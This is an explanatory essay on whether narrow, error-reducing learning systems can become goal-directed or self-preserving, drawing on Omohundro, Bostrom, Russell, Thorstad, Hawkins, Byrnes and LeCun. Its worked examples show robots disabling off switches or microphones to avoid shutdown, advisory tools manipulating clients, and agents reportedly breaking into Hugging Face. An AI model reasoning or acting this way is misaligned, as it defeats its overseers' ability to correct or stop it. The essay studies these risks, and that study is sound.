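# Can narrow, modular learning systems trained to reduce error become goal-directed or self-preserving?

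## The question and the ideas it rests on

Machine learning is the practice of building software by training it. Engineers supply examples instead of writing out the rules the software will follow, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs are good enough to use. Almost all of today's artificial intelligence is built this way. For two decades or more, researchers have disagreed about whether machine learning could produce a system that pursues goals of its own and resists attempts to switch it off.

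Some people argue that an AI built from specialised modules would have no destructive goals and no drive to stay alive. One module might recognise images, another forecast electricity demand and another translate. Each is trained by a simple rule that only makes its outputs less wrong, and the rule makes no reference to survival, power or harm. Some defenders of this view also point to AI's origins. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* ties the survival instinct to evolution, which AI never went through. Critics answer that a survival drive can arise without anyone building it in, because staying switched on is useful for almost any goal, and that a system capable enough to be of general use will have goals.

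Much of this turns on what the training rule actually does, and on what people mean by "specialised" and "goal".

### Training by reducing error

The smallest possible example is a predictor with a single adjustable number, its weight, written w. Given an input x, it predicts w times x. Training supplies the correct answer, or target, and the error is the target minus the prediction. The rule then changes the weight:

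new w = old w + (learning rate × error × x)

The learning rate is a small constant that scales each correction. With x = 2, a target of 6, a starting weight of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction is 2 and the error is 4. The weight grows by 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 0.8, to 1.8, which raises the prediction to 3.6. In the next round the error is 2.4, so the weight rises to 2.28 and the prediction to 4.56. Each round leaves 60% of the previous error, so the corrections shrink towards zero as the prediction approaches 6 and the weight approaches 3.

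The formula includes x because x measures how much a change in w changes the output. If x were 0, changing w would not affect the prediction, so the rule would leave w unchanged.

Two features of this toy example matter later. First, training changes the weight, while the target stays fixed whatever the predictor outputs. Second, the training rule is part of the training code, not the trained predictor. The trained predictor just multiplies by 3, and contains no error term and no process for reducing errors. This supports the reassuring view, since a system trained to reduce error need not have error reduction as a goal. It also supports the critics, because the rule evaluates only outputs, and in a large network many different internal processes could produce the same outputs.

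The same idea applies to a deep network, which has many layers and often billions of weights. A procedure called backpropagation works backwards from the error to calculate how strongly each weight affected it, which is the role x played above. Training then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

For language, the target is the next word (strictly, the next "token", a word or word-fragment) in an existing text. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) explains that training lowers the model's average "surprise", the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Using logarithms to base 2, a model that gave the right token a probability of one in eight has a surprise of 3, and a model that gave it a probability of one in two has a surprise of 1. The average surprise combines the gap between the model's probabilities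 and the true pattern of human writing, which training can close, with the unpredictability of human writing itself, which training cannot remove.

Reinforcement learning works differently, because it has no correct answer to copy. It scores what the system does with a number, the reward, and strengthens behaviour that led to higher scores. In chess, an error-reduction trainer takes a position and adjusts the network towards the move a grandmaster played there, whether or not the network's own move would have won. A reinforcement learner plays the game out, and training strengthens the moves that came before a win. Because everything that happens between the move and the result affects the weights, training also strengthens behaviour that raises the score in ways the designers did not foresee. Levine warns that it is often false to say such a system will "want" reward, especially when it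 meets conditions unlike those in training.

### Narrow, modular and error-reducing

The reassuring claim bundles together three properties which people often treat as one. A system is narrow if its training covers one task or domain, such as forecasting weather or evaluating chess positions. It is modular if it consists of separately trained or semi-independent parts. And its objective is error-reducing if training moves its outputs towards known answers. Any of these can occur without the other two:

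- A single network that learns one video game from its score is narrow, but it has no modules and its training runs on reward.
- A household robot with separate parts for seeing, talking and moving is modular. It may still do hundreds of different jobs, and reward may have trained every part.
- A language model fresh from next-word training is error-reducing through and through. It is also one undivided network, and its subject matter is more or less everything people write about.

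Prediction, the last case, covers more than one small task. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that many specific tasks are special cases of prediction, including hacking and social manipulation, which partly involve predicting computer networks and people. Benthall is not an alarmist, and the paper sets out to refute a well-known argument about superintelligence. But the observation means that an error-reducing objective does not limit the range of things a system can do.

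Suppose one module predicts what would follow from each possible action, another rates how desirable each outcome is, and a few lines of code pick the action with the best rating. The assembled system plans, although neither module does, and both modules could have been trained to reduce error. A finding about the parts therefore may not hold for the whole, so an argument that starts from narrow tasks must also show that its conclusion applies to a large system built out of them.

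### What counts as goal-directed

There are two common ways to define goal-directed behaviour. Under the outward definition, which concerns only what a system does, a system is goal-directed if it reaches the same outcome from many starting points and adjusts when obstacles appear. The inward definition requires internal machinery that represents an outcome, predicts where different actions would lead, and chooses between them on that basis. Researchers call a trained network that runs this kind of search a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser.

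Even a thermostat can pass the outward test, because it returns a room to the same temperature on cold or mild days, with the window open or shut. Levine suggests wiring the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. It then responds to a cold room by cooling it, and the colder the room gets, the more strongly it signals for cooling. The thermostat tracked a temperature only while the machinery around it stayed fixed. A system that kept succeeding through such rewirings would need some model of which mechanism does what. A theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Levine sets out, makes this exact for a certain class of decision problems. If an agent responds almost optimally to a wide enough family of changes in its environment, an observer can extract an approximate causal model of that environment from the agent's behaviour alone.

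A demanding behavioural test therefore gives some evidence about an agent's internal workings, but not enough to treat the definitions as equivalent. The theorem does not establish how, or whether, the agent represents that model internally. Its method also assumes that the agent's goal is known. Without that knowledge, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goal and world model.

The choice of definition matters because two people can agree about every observation and still disagree about whether a system "has goals". For example, a language model might run in a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and carries out its outputs. Suppose a user asks it to book a flight, and when the first website returns an error, it tries another, and then a third. This is goal-directed behaviour by the outward definition, even if the model is "just predicting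 text". Whether it meets the inward definition is unknown until somebody examines the network. A network might also contain planning machinery that never shows in its behaviour, because its task never puts an obstacle in the way. The outward definition is the one that matters to an engineer who has to switch the system off. The inward one is useful for guessing what the system will do in a situation that nobody has tested.

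Levine thinks AI agents can have goals, because their behaviour is easier to predict if one describes them as pursuing something. A common objection is that software never has goals and that any goal belongs to the person operating it. Levine accepts this for calculators and compilers but not for AI agents, and gives the example of a July 2026 hacking incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of breaking into the site, which another AI agent, not a human, had given them.

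Active inference, a tradition from theoretical neuroscience, blurs the line between predicting and pursuing by treating a goal as a prediction that the agent works to make true. When prediction and world don't match, the agent can change either one. The system in the one-weight example can only change its prediction, since the target cannot move. A system that picks its actions to keep its own surprise low can also change the world. Levine notes that without a separate goal, such a system would head for the most predictable place it could find, a dark and quiet room.

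### Survival as a means to something else

"Survival drive" also has two meanings. A built-in drive is a tendency to value continued existence for its own sake, as people seem to. An instrumental subgoal is something pursued because it helps with another goal, as staying switched on helps with finishing a task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the second kind in Scientific American, using the example of a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. Such a robot has an incentive to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee while switched off.

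The best-known argument for this comes from Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used the word "drives" for tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, found the word misleading, because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, and nobody says that they have a drive to do it. Bostrom also grants that designers could build an agent that places no final value on its own survival. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

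1. The system has a goal, and it chooses actions according to how well they are likely to serve that goal. (This is a premise. Nothing in the argument establishes it.)
2. The goal extends into the future, so there will still be something to do for it later.
3. In many situations, a system that is still running later can do more for the goal than one that somebody has switched off.
4. The system therefore has an instrumental reason to keep running, even if it attaches no value to its own existence.
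5. The more intelligent the system is, the more likely it is to recognise this reason.
6. Unless something else outweighs the reason, the system will tend to act against attempts to switch it off.

Suppose a chess robot would win an average of 80 games over the coming year if it stayed plugged in, but there is an even chance that its owner will unplug it before the first game. If it does nothing, its expected total is 40 wins. If it gives up one win to block access to the plug, its expected total is 79. A robot that maximises expected wins will therefore block access to the plug, even though its calculation gives survival no value of its own.

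The same reasoning applies to changes to the goal itself. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines someone trying to change the robot so that it also plays checkers. The robot would resist because it would then play less chess. Bostrom regards preserving the goal as, in a sense, a more basic kind of self-preservation than staying switched on, because software can copy itself. Losing one machine may matter little if a copy keeps pursuing the goal.

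The weakest step in the argument is from having a reason to acting on it, and the philosopher David Thorstad has made this objection most forcefully. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates the claim that something would help an agent reach its goal from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even if certain to get away with it, because other things matter too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) applies this to off switches. An agent may have several goals, and some, such as respect for human preferences, could conflict with staying on. In the chess example, if the robot gets a penalty worth 50 wins for interfering with the plug, blocking it scores 29 and leaving it alone scores 40, so the robot does not interfere.

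This objection is sound, but it leaves much of the thesis intact. Omohundro had already allowed for counteracting tendencies, and a designer would still have to get the penalty right. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also gives some formal support for a milder version of the thesis. It works out what rational agents would do if their basic desires were picked at random, and finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving the desires they have. These biases are far from enough to predict that a given machine will fight its operators.

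For systems trained to reduce error, the premise that the system already has a goal matters more than anything that follows from it. Omohundro's claims cover advanced AI "of any design" because of how he defines intelligence. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) defines an intelligent system as one that is attempting to accomplish some goal by taking actions in the world. Any system that fits this definition satisfies the premise, but a pure predictor may not fit it. Omohundro also gives a separate reason to expect systems to become consistent maximisers. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its resources, so there is pressure to remove such loops. That pressure makes inconsistent goals consistent, but it does not give a goal to a system that has none.

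Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) disputes Omohundro's argument, which it reads as covering AI of the kind that already exists. An ordinary chess engine searches for wins, so it passes most tests for planning. But its options are legal moves and its outcomes are board positions. None of its moves can affect its power supply, and nothing in its search represents being unplugged. Omohundro's robot has the same goal but far more knowledge and far more options, and much of the argument depends on these additions.

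### Where present systems fall

Networks that forecast the weather or predict how a protein folds largely fit the reassuring view that narrow systems don't develop goals of their own. Their training compares outputs with recorded answers, and people decide what to do with the results. If the input data are poor, the forecast gets worse, and the network does nothing to obtain better data. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a similar point about Sora, a video generator, in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026): nobody expects it to secure its own power supply before producing a clip. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argues in the same essay that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will work out that it must survive to do what people ask of it. His claim is about agents that form subgoals, and a video generator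 gives little sign of being one, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

Chat assistants are harder to classify. They begin as imitation learners, trained to predict what a human would write next, and at that stage they are error-reducing but not narrow. Levine lists the later stages of training: training to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences, "character training" to shape personality and values, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer can check. Because error reduction is only part of this training, showing that next-word prediction is harmless would not be enough to show how the finished assistant will behave.

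Early chatbots replied to a prompt and stopped, but newer models browse the web, write and run code, and work through long projects, so they are goal-directed by the outward definition at least some of the time. In some tests, they have kept working after a warning that the next step would shut them down. Thorstad reviews one such experiment and notes that the models had been told to finish a task and had no evidence that shutdown would do more than interrupt the task.

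## The case that drives come from evolution and not from learning

Animals that avoided death left more offspring than animals that didn't, which is why animals today try hard to stay alive. The most common argument against survival drives in machines is that natural selection gave animals this drive, so a machine that never went through natural selection has no reason to have it.

### The argument from natural selection

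Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer then at Facebook, made this argument in a 2019 essay for Scientific American. They think people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in primate history, when clever animals rose in rank and had more young. They describe intelligence as a tool, like horns or sharp claws, that helps an animal pursue its goals but doesn't determine them. They say natural selection set animals' goals separately, and people set the goals of AI systems.

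Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans mostly live alone. Males of both species fight over access to females, so Zador and LeCun link dominance more to testosterone than to intelligence. This is reasonable evidence that an animal can be intelligent without seeking dominance. But it doesn't show that an animal can be intelligent without a survival drive, because elephants and orangutans of both sexes flee from danger. Comparing animals can't settle that question, since natural selection shaped all of them. Zador and LeCun explain how animals got their survival drive, but this doesn't rule out such a drive having another origin.

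To close this gap, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that the word "goal" covers two very different things. An evolved creature has a bundle of non-negotiable drives that hold in every context and belong to a coherent self, while a program has a narrow target that applies only in one setting. Boudry's essay for Human Progress gives the example of a chess engine, which never resists a reboot, even when it is one move from checkmate.

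This distinction rests on what Boudry calls a "locus of interest", meaning something whose own future depends on the outcome. A moth with deceptive markings doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but its genes benefit because they become more common when the deception works. A deployed language model that outputs a falsehood doesn't benefit in this way, since fooling a user doesn't produce more copies of the model. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of dogs, with developers as breeders who select for friendliness and obedience. Boudry makes an exception for AI that copies itself in the wild. After millions of rounds of unsupervised selection, it could become as hard to get rid of as a weed, and Boudry would ban its release.

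This is a good reason not to expect a machine to value survival for its own sake. But it depends heavily on the words "once deployed", because reinforcement learning does create a feedback loop during training. If convincing falsehoods score well, training strengthens whatever produced them. The instrumental argument also requires only a task and a system that plans, not a locus of interest.

Boudry's answer to the instrumental argument is that designers should give machines conditional goals, which apply only while the machine is running and always give way to new instructions. They might also add a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the reward to zero. This is advice about what to build, and it can easily go wrong, as the zero-reward rule shows. Suppose a robot earns 1 for delivering coffee and 0 otherwise, and its owner reaches for the off switch before the coffee is ready. The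 robot gets 0 if it allows the shutdown or if its resistance is detected, and 1 if it resists undetected, so resisting is never worse than obeying and is sometimes better. The rule would deter a robot that had already earned reward it could lose, but for a single task the penalty has to leave a resisting robot worse off than an obedient one.

Boudry also says language models sit idle until somebody asks them something. That is true of a model on its own, but a scaffold keeps it running without further requests, and agents built this way now work on a single task for hours.

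### A map that wants nothing

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins reaches a similar conclusion from the structure of the brain. He holds that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, learns a model of the world by predicting sensory input and correcting itself when a prediction is wrong. This process closely resembles error-reduction training.

On this view, hunger, fear and aggression come from older parts of the brain. The neocortex is like a map, which people can use for good or ill but which has no goals of its own. A machine that copied only the neocortex would understand the world but have no motives unless its designers deliberately added them. The podcaster Sam Harris debated AI risk with Hawkins in *The Future of Intelligence* (2021). According to datadoodle's *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, Hawkins granted there was a risk but denied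 it was existential, because machines would have only the brain that people gave them.

The computer scientist Kjell Hole set this out as a formal argument:

1. Emotions originate outside the neocortex.
2. The neocortex needs emotions to create goals, and to reach them.
3. A neocortex cut off from emotions therefore creates no goals.

The first premise has experimental support. Stimulating deep regions of the brain reliably produces seven basic emotional responses, which the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp called seeking, lust, rage, fear, panic, care and play. All mammals appear to share them, although the neocortex varies considerably between species. But the boundary between emotion and learning is less clear than the premise suggests. Hole excludes the amygdala from the proposed machine because the amygdala handles emotion, whereas Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like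 AI, counts it as part of the brain's learning system and assigns the steering to the hypothalamus and brainstem.

The second premise is much weaker, and Hole acknowledges that neuroscience supports it only indirectly. The main evidence comes from Antonio Damasio's patients, whose brain damage had sharply reduced their emotions. Their intellect was largely intact, but they made disastrous decisions and often could not decide at all. This suggests that a human brain needs emotion to choose well between options. It doesn't establish that the patients had no goals, since someone who makes a disastrous decision is still pursuing something. The patients' brains had also evolved to work with emotional signals, so the effects of losing those signals don't show that other kinds of systems need them.

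Hole adds some thought experiments with virtual reality. In one, a person riding a virtual roller coaster intends to enjoy it to the end, but starts to feel sick and now wants only to take the headset off. This shows at most that emotion is enough to create a goal, while Hole needs to show that emotion is necessary. Hole argues that it is necessary because the models in a neocortex without emotion are only maps, so it has no goals. But that is the conclusion the two premises were supposed to prove, so the argument depends on Hawkins's analogy.

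Even if the analogy is right about brains, it may not carry over to machines. Hole accepts that the isolated neocortex can imagine futures and test the likely results of different actions, but doesn't count the intermediate steps toward a solution as subgoals, because the system doesn't define them in advance. This is a point about wording, since a machine that kept finding such steps around obstacles would still be goal-directed by the outward definition.

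Hole's proposed "tool AI" does have goals, which its designers put in by hand. Its two permanent aims are to learn about the world and to answer users' questions. A novelty detector directs its attention to unfamiliar things, a progress monitor stops it from getting stuck on things it can't learn, and a time limit ends its attempts to answer hard questions. When it is unsure what users prefer, it asks them. Each finished tool works in one field, such as medicine or law, and people check its answers before acting on them.

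These precautions are sensible, and they would do more for safety than the tool's lack of emotions. The aim "learn about the world" has no end point, and a machine can't learn any more once it is switched off. Whether the tool would try to avoid being switched off depends on how its curiosity works. A tool that only picks the most novel thing within reach never takes the off switch into account, but one that plans a long programme of experiments might. Hole also accepts that tools could pick up unintended goals from their human teachers, and calls for repeated testing to catch them.

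### What goes in the Judge

Byrnes gives the most detailed reply to Hawkins. Byrnes thinks Hawkins is broadly right about how the neocortex learns and accepts that motivation is separate from intelligence, but argues that people want machines that do things. A construction robot on Mars that understands everything but does nothing is useless, so somebody has to supply the motivation.

In Hawkins's example, the old brain signals hunger, and the neocortex proposes two routes to food, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. The neocortex has no preference between them, but the old brain reacts to "tiger" and rejects the second. Byrnes turns this into a design with two parts, a planner that proposes ideas and a "Judge" that scores them, and asks what code should go in the Judge.

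The Judge can't be a second intelligent machine that understands the world, because that machine would need a motivation of its own and the problem would start again. So Byrnes supposes that it is fairly simple, which means that it can't understand the plans it is scoring. Suppose the robot has to build a Mars colony. The colony needs an oxygen machine, the oxygen machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant that nobody packed. The robot has to think of a way to get some, and the Judge has to favour the promising ideas without knowing what a lubricant is. Byrnes's solution is to pass approval backwards along the chain:

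1. The Judge starts with one thing marked as good, the finished colony. (Byrnes doesn't know how to write even this step.)
2. The planner imagines an oxygen machine helping to make the colony possible. The Judge stores the planner's internal pattern for "oxygen machine" as good too.
3. The gear gets approval from the oxygen machine in the same way, and the lubricant gets it from the gear.
4. When the planner now thinks of a way to obtain lubricant, the Judge scores the idea highly.

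Byrnes thinks the brain has a mechanism of this kind, largely in the basal ganglia. The mechanism lets a machine work on a subgoal without reviewing the whole chain of reasons each time, but it can go wrong in two ways. First, the code in the Judge may not match what its designers wanted, as when a machine running a company is told to raise the share price and learns to hack the stock exchange. Second, the stored approvals may drift away from what the Judge would approve given the results. Byrnes's example of drift is Hawkins, who looks forward in his book to the neocortex overruling the old brain that gave it its motives.

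Byrnes uses the same design to answer one of Hawkins's objections, which asks why anyone would build a machine that accepts a first request and then ignores a second. Byrnes replies that someone could do so unintentionally. Suppose a robot is fetching coffee and detects its owner coming to ask for tea instead. The planner predicts that, after the new instruction, the robot will pursue only tea and the coffee will never arrive. The Judge still scores plans by whether they end in coffee, so it rejects that future. The planner then generates a plan to switch off the microphone, and the Judge accepts it. The robot would have followed the new instruction if it had received it, but the danger arises earlier, while the Judge is still using the old goal to score the prospect of a new one.

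A simple safety module could block the robot from copying its own code, but a robot motivated to copy itself would treat the module as another obstacle, and the robot is much cleverer than the module. Byrnes would still install it, but thinks it would stay reliable only if the robot were also motivated to keep it.

The reply depends on four assumptions, which Byrnes lists. To interfere with its off switch, a machine needs foresight, some awareness of itself and its surroundings, the ability to reason across different subjects, and an objective that doesn't already include deferring to its overseers. Removing any one of these might avoid the problem, and researchers are working on all four. The reply therefore undermines Hawkins's claim that designers would have to add resistance to shutdown deliberately, but it doesn't establish that a capable machine will resist.

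One reader questioned whether the Judge had to be simple, and suggested using a complicated neural network trained only to recognise patterns, with no motives. Byrnes was open to this but didn't know which examples to train it on. Such a Judge would itself be trained to reduce error, so the whole machine could plan even though all its parts were predictors.

### Monty's goal-states

Hawkins's ideas now exist as working software. He founded the Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 281*, to turn his theory into technology. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes the project's first system, Monty.

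Monty consists of many semi-independent learning modules, each of which can recognise whole objects on its own. Each module receives only a small patch of input, as a fingertip does, and builds a model of which features sit where on an object. The modules then compare candidate objects. If one fingertip touches a rim and another touches a handle, both modules have "coffee mug" among their candidates, and the relative positions of the fingers help confirm it. Monty learns by quickly associating features with locations, which the project likens to learning in the brain, and it learns continuously instead of training on a fixed dataset.

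Each module can also output a "goal-state", a target for some part of the system to reach. If a module's input fits two different objects, the module can compute where to move the sensor to distinguish them. A high-level module can split a complex goal-state into simpler ones for the modules below, and the motor system turns these into movement. The design also allows goal-states that involve changing the world, such as pressing a button or moving an object on a table.

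These are real goals in a limited sense. The module represents a state that doesn't yet exist and uses its model to choose how to reach it, which roughly meets the inward definition of goal-directed behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the picture of a map that has no goals, because in Monty the modules that learn the map also propose where to go. The motor system has no knowledge of objects and depends on these modules for its targets.

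But Monty's goal-states are very different from a survival drive. In the tests Clay and colleagues describe, Monty mostly recognises objects, and each episode ends when it has identified one object or run out of steps. It usually moves to reduce its uncertainty about the object, and nothing in such a task would give it a reason to model its own power supply. The project's aims go much further and include long-term planning, manipulating the world to reach goals, and modelling other agents, which are among the ingredients on Byrnes's list. If the project succeeds, Monty's safety will depend less on its modules than on whatever decides which goal-states to pursue.

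### Does any goal bring survival with it?

The best-known argument over this question took place on Facebook in 2019, after LeCun posted his essay with Zador. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread. Stuart Russell, whose coffee-fetching robot was already a standard example, replied with a small mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions to collect reward. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human may switch the agent off before it does so, and the agent has a button that switches off the human.

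As with the chess robot and its plug, the best policy is to press the button to prevent a shutdown, however unlikely the shutdown is. Russell argued that nobody had built hatred, ambition or a survival instinct into the system.

Zador objected that the solution was unnatural, because killing humans invites retaliation. The model can include retaliation by subtracting, say, 0.2 of a coffee when the robot presses the button. Pressing it is then no longer worthwhile to avoid a 10% risk of shutdown, which loses 0.1 of a coffee on average, but is still worthwhile to avoid a 30% risk. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could just put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things safety researchers are trying to prevent.

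LeCun gave five answers of his own:

- Once the coffee arrives, the robot has no more reason to protect itself.
- Only very stupid designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards.
- Designers would keep a way of adding new terms to the objective when something went wrong.
- Even a superintelligent machine is physically vulnerable, just as a virus can kill a person far cleverer than itself.
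- A specialised machine built to stop a rogue one would win, given similar computing power.

All of these objections are compatible with Russell's result. Even if the first is right, the robot has a reason to avoid being switched off until it delivers the coffee, and it would keep that reason indefinitely if its job were to keep an office supplied. The others concern what people would do to prevent or contain the behaviour. LeCun, for example, compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which would certainly kill people but which no sane company would build.

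LeCun's one argument about the strength of the drive was that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than hard-wired objectives, because otherwise orangutans would try to dominate each other. That may well be true of orangutans, whose reasoning has to compete with many built-in urges. But Russell's agent has no goal besides fetching coffee, so how weak a subgoal is depends on what other objectives the designers include.

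When the two then argued about Facebook itself, LeCun mentioned that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof that clever people do give powerful systems the wrong objective, and LeCun as proof that they notice and fix it. Both readings fit the facts, but the case is weak evidence about more capable systems because Facebook's software, unlike Byrnes's coffee robot, had no way to anticipate the correction and plan around it.

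Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, said the dispute came down to whether people can align machines' objectives with human values. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell would not. By then the debate had little to do with evolution. LeCun's remaining point about learning was that existing systems were not autonomous. He said developers trained them in advance and the systems then carried out their task without regard to the objective, so they couldn't depart from what they had learned on their own initiative. He added that nobody yet had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies for pursuing an objective in the real world.

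### The drives LeCun would build in

Three years later, LeCun proposed such a design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) summarises its six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. A world model, trained largely to predict what comes next in video, predicts the results of different actions. A cost module scores those results, and an actor searches for the actions with the lowest total cost. A short-term memory stores states and costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for each task.

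The cost module has two halves. Training can't change the first, the intrinsic cost, which measures the agent's immediate "discomfort". Meta AI gives damage to the agent as an example. The other half, the critic, learns to predict future discomfort. In his 2022 lecture slides, LeCun labels the intrinsic cost "hard-wired drives and behaviors" and says the critic "implements subgoals".

LeCun's design is very close to Byrnes's picture. The world model corresponds to Hawkins's map, the intrinsic cost to the Judge, and the critic to the stored approvals. The largest module learns by reducing prediction error, and the whole system is goal-directed because LeCun designed it to be. It may even include a simple form of self-protection, added on purpose.

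An agent that avoids damage may or may not resist shutdown, and in this design the outcome depends on a detail of the cost function. If the cost module counts only discomfort that the agent experiences, shutdown looks attractive, because a switched-off agent has no further costs. If it scores the state of the world at the end of the plan, shutdown looks bad, because an unfinished task still counts against the agent. Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the design could lead to controllable and kind AI only if somebody solves a hard technical problem centred on the intrinsic cost.

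In August 2025, LeCun responded to Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to give AI something like maternal instincts. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun* quotes him calling the proposal a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI", in which a system can act only to complete the objectives people give it, within hard-wired guardrails. For LeCun, the two most important guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy. The Decoder reports simpler ones, including a rule against swinging a robot arm near people, especially while it holds a kitchen knife. LeCun described these guardrails as the AI equivalent of instincts or drives in animals.

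So LeCun no longer relies mainly on machines having no drives. He expects engineers to choose the drives, and to choose well. A rule about a robot arm is fairly easy to specify because sensors can measure distance and speed. Nobody has a comparable measurement for submission or empathy, the guardrails that would have to stop the robot from switching off its microphone.

LeCun's comments on recent incidents also concern engineering more than evolution. When Forlini asked him about the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July, he replied that such agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Better sandboxes might well have prevented the break-in. But Russell's robot also does exactly what its owner asked,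 so such obedience doesn't count against the instrumental argument. And in Levine's account, the agents got their goal from another AI agent, not from a person.

LeCun made a similar argument in Seoul that October. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction, partly because present systems are not clever enough to control humanity. He also said that future robots will need a completely new kind of AI that predicts what comes next and can do things nobody trained it to do. In 2019, one of his reasons for not worrying had been that trained systems could not do such things.

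## The case for dividing general ability among specialised services

LeCun would give capable machines drives and rely on engineers to choose those drives well. Other researchers hope to avoid that choice by never building a machine that needs drives. They accept that AI may eventually outperform people at every task, but they think software that only gives advice, or a large collection of specialised programs, can provide that ability.

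### Google Maps as a model for powerful AI

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, named the advice-only version "tool AI". Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was reviewing a non-profit that worked on making superintelligent machines friendly. He complained that the non-profit assumed such machines would be agents, and offered Google Maps as a counterexample. It plans routes far better than he can. It scores several routes on distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it, and the software has no reason to trick anyone into taking it.

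Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent using two short programs. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then displays that action, its likely effects and some alternatives, while the agent carries the action out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the next step, they can have the program display the action instead of carrying it out. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its top candidates with their scores.

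Some people had told Karnofsky that a tool would need to act to gather data. He replied that it could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more. Others thought a self-improving AI would have to be an agent, and he answered that an improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. The hardest objection was that somebody would switch on the agent version to get ahead of rivals. Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless would ignore safety research too, so the remedy was security. His reply is a fair criticism of the non-profit's plans, but it leaves open whether tools would survive competition with agents.

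### What a good answer involves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the non-profit, answered a month later in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He accepted that a planning tool might turn out to be the best design, but thought the phrase "show people a plan" hid most of the difficulty. Such a tool has to work out what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain the plan to a human. Nobody knew how to build any of these parts at the required level.

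Explaining a tool's answers may be the hardest part. The true explanation for why the chess computer Deep Blue has to move a pawn is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A more advanced tool might produce a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, but no human could check that the protein folds as predicted, so users would have to trust the answer.

Designers could require answers that people understand and accept, but then the program has to model those people, and its plan can rely on their reactions. Yudkowsky gives an example from one of his readers, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and near, and the patient gives up on life and dies, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

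*Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012) describes a similar problem with the summaries. A real plan might consist of an algorithm to run, a laboratory to fund and an email to a politician, so the user would depend on the program's description of where these steps lead. Armstrong also pointed out that a plan fails if people abandon it halfway. A search for successful plans will therefore favour those that nobody wants to stop, at least until it is too late.

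Whether an advisory program has an incentive to manipulate its client depends on how it scores plans. Suppose plan A works 90% of the time if adopted, but sounds so alarming that the client has only a 50% chance of adopting it. Plan B works 60% of the time and sounds pleasant, so its chance of adoption is 95%. If the program scores each plan on the assumption that the client adopts it, A ranks first, by 0.90 to 0.60. If it instead scores the outcome it expects after giving its advice, B ranks first, by 0.57 to 0.45, and the program could score higher still by making A sound safer than it is. Only the second method gives it an incentive to manipulate the client. Drexler recommends the first method for this reason in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), though he warns that competition may still favour advisers with "perversely appealing messages".

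Better scoring doesn't answer a later argument in Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014). The best plan makes full use of the client's resources, which include a very capable AI. Even an honest tool, asked for the best way to run a company, might therefore recommend that the company put the tool in charge, and only the person reading the recommendation could then keep it from becoming an agent.

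### Services that build services

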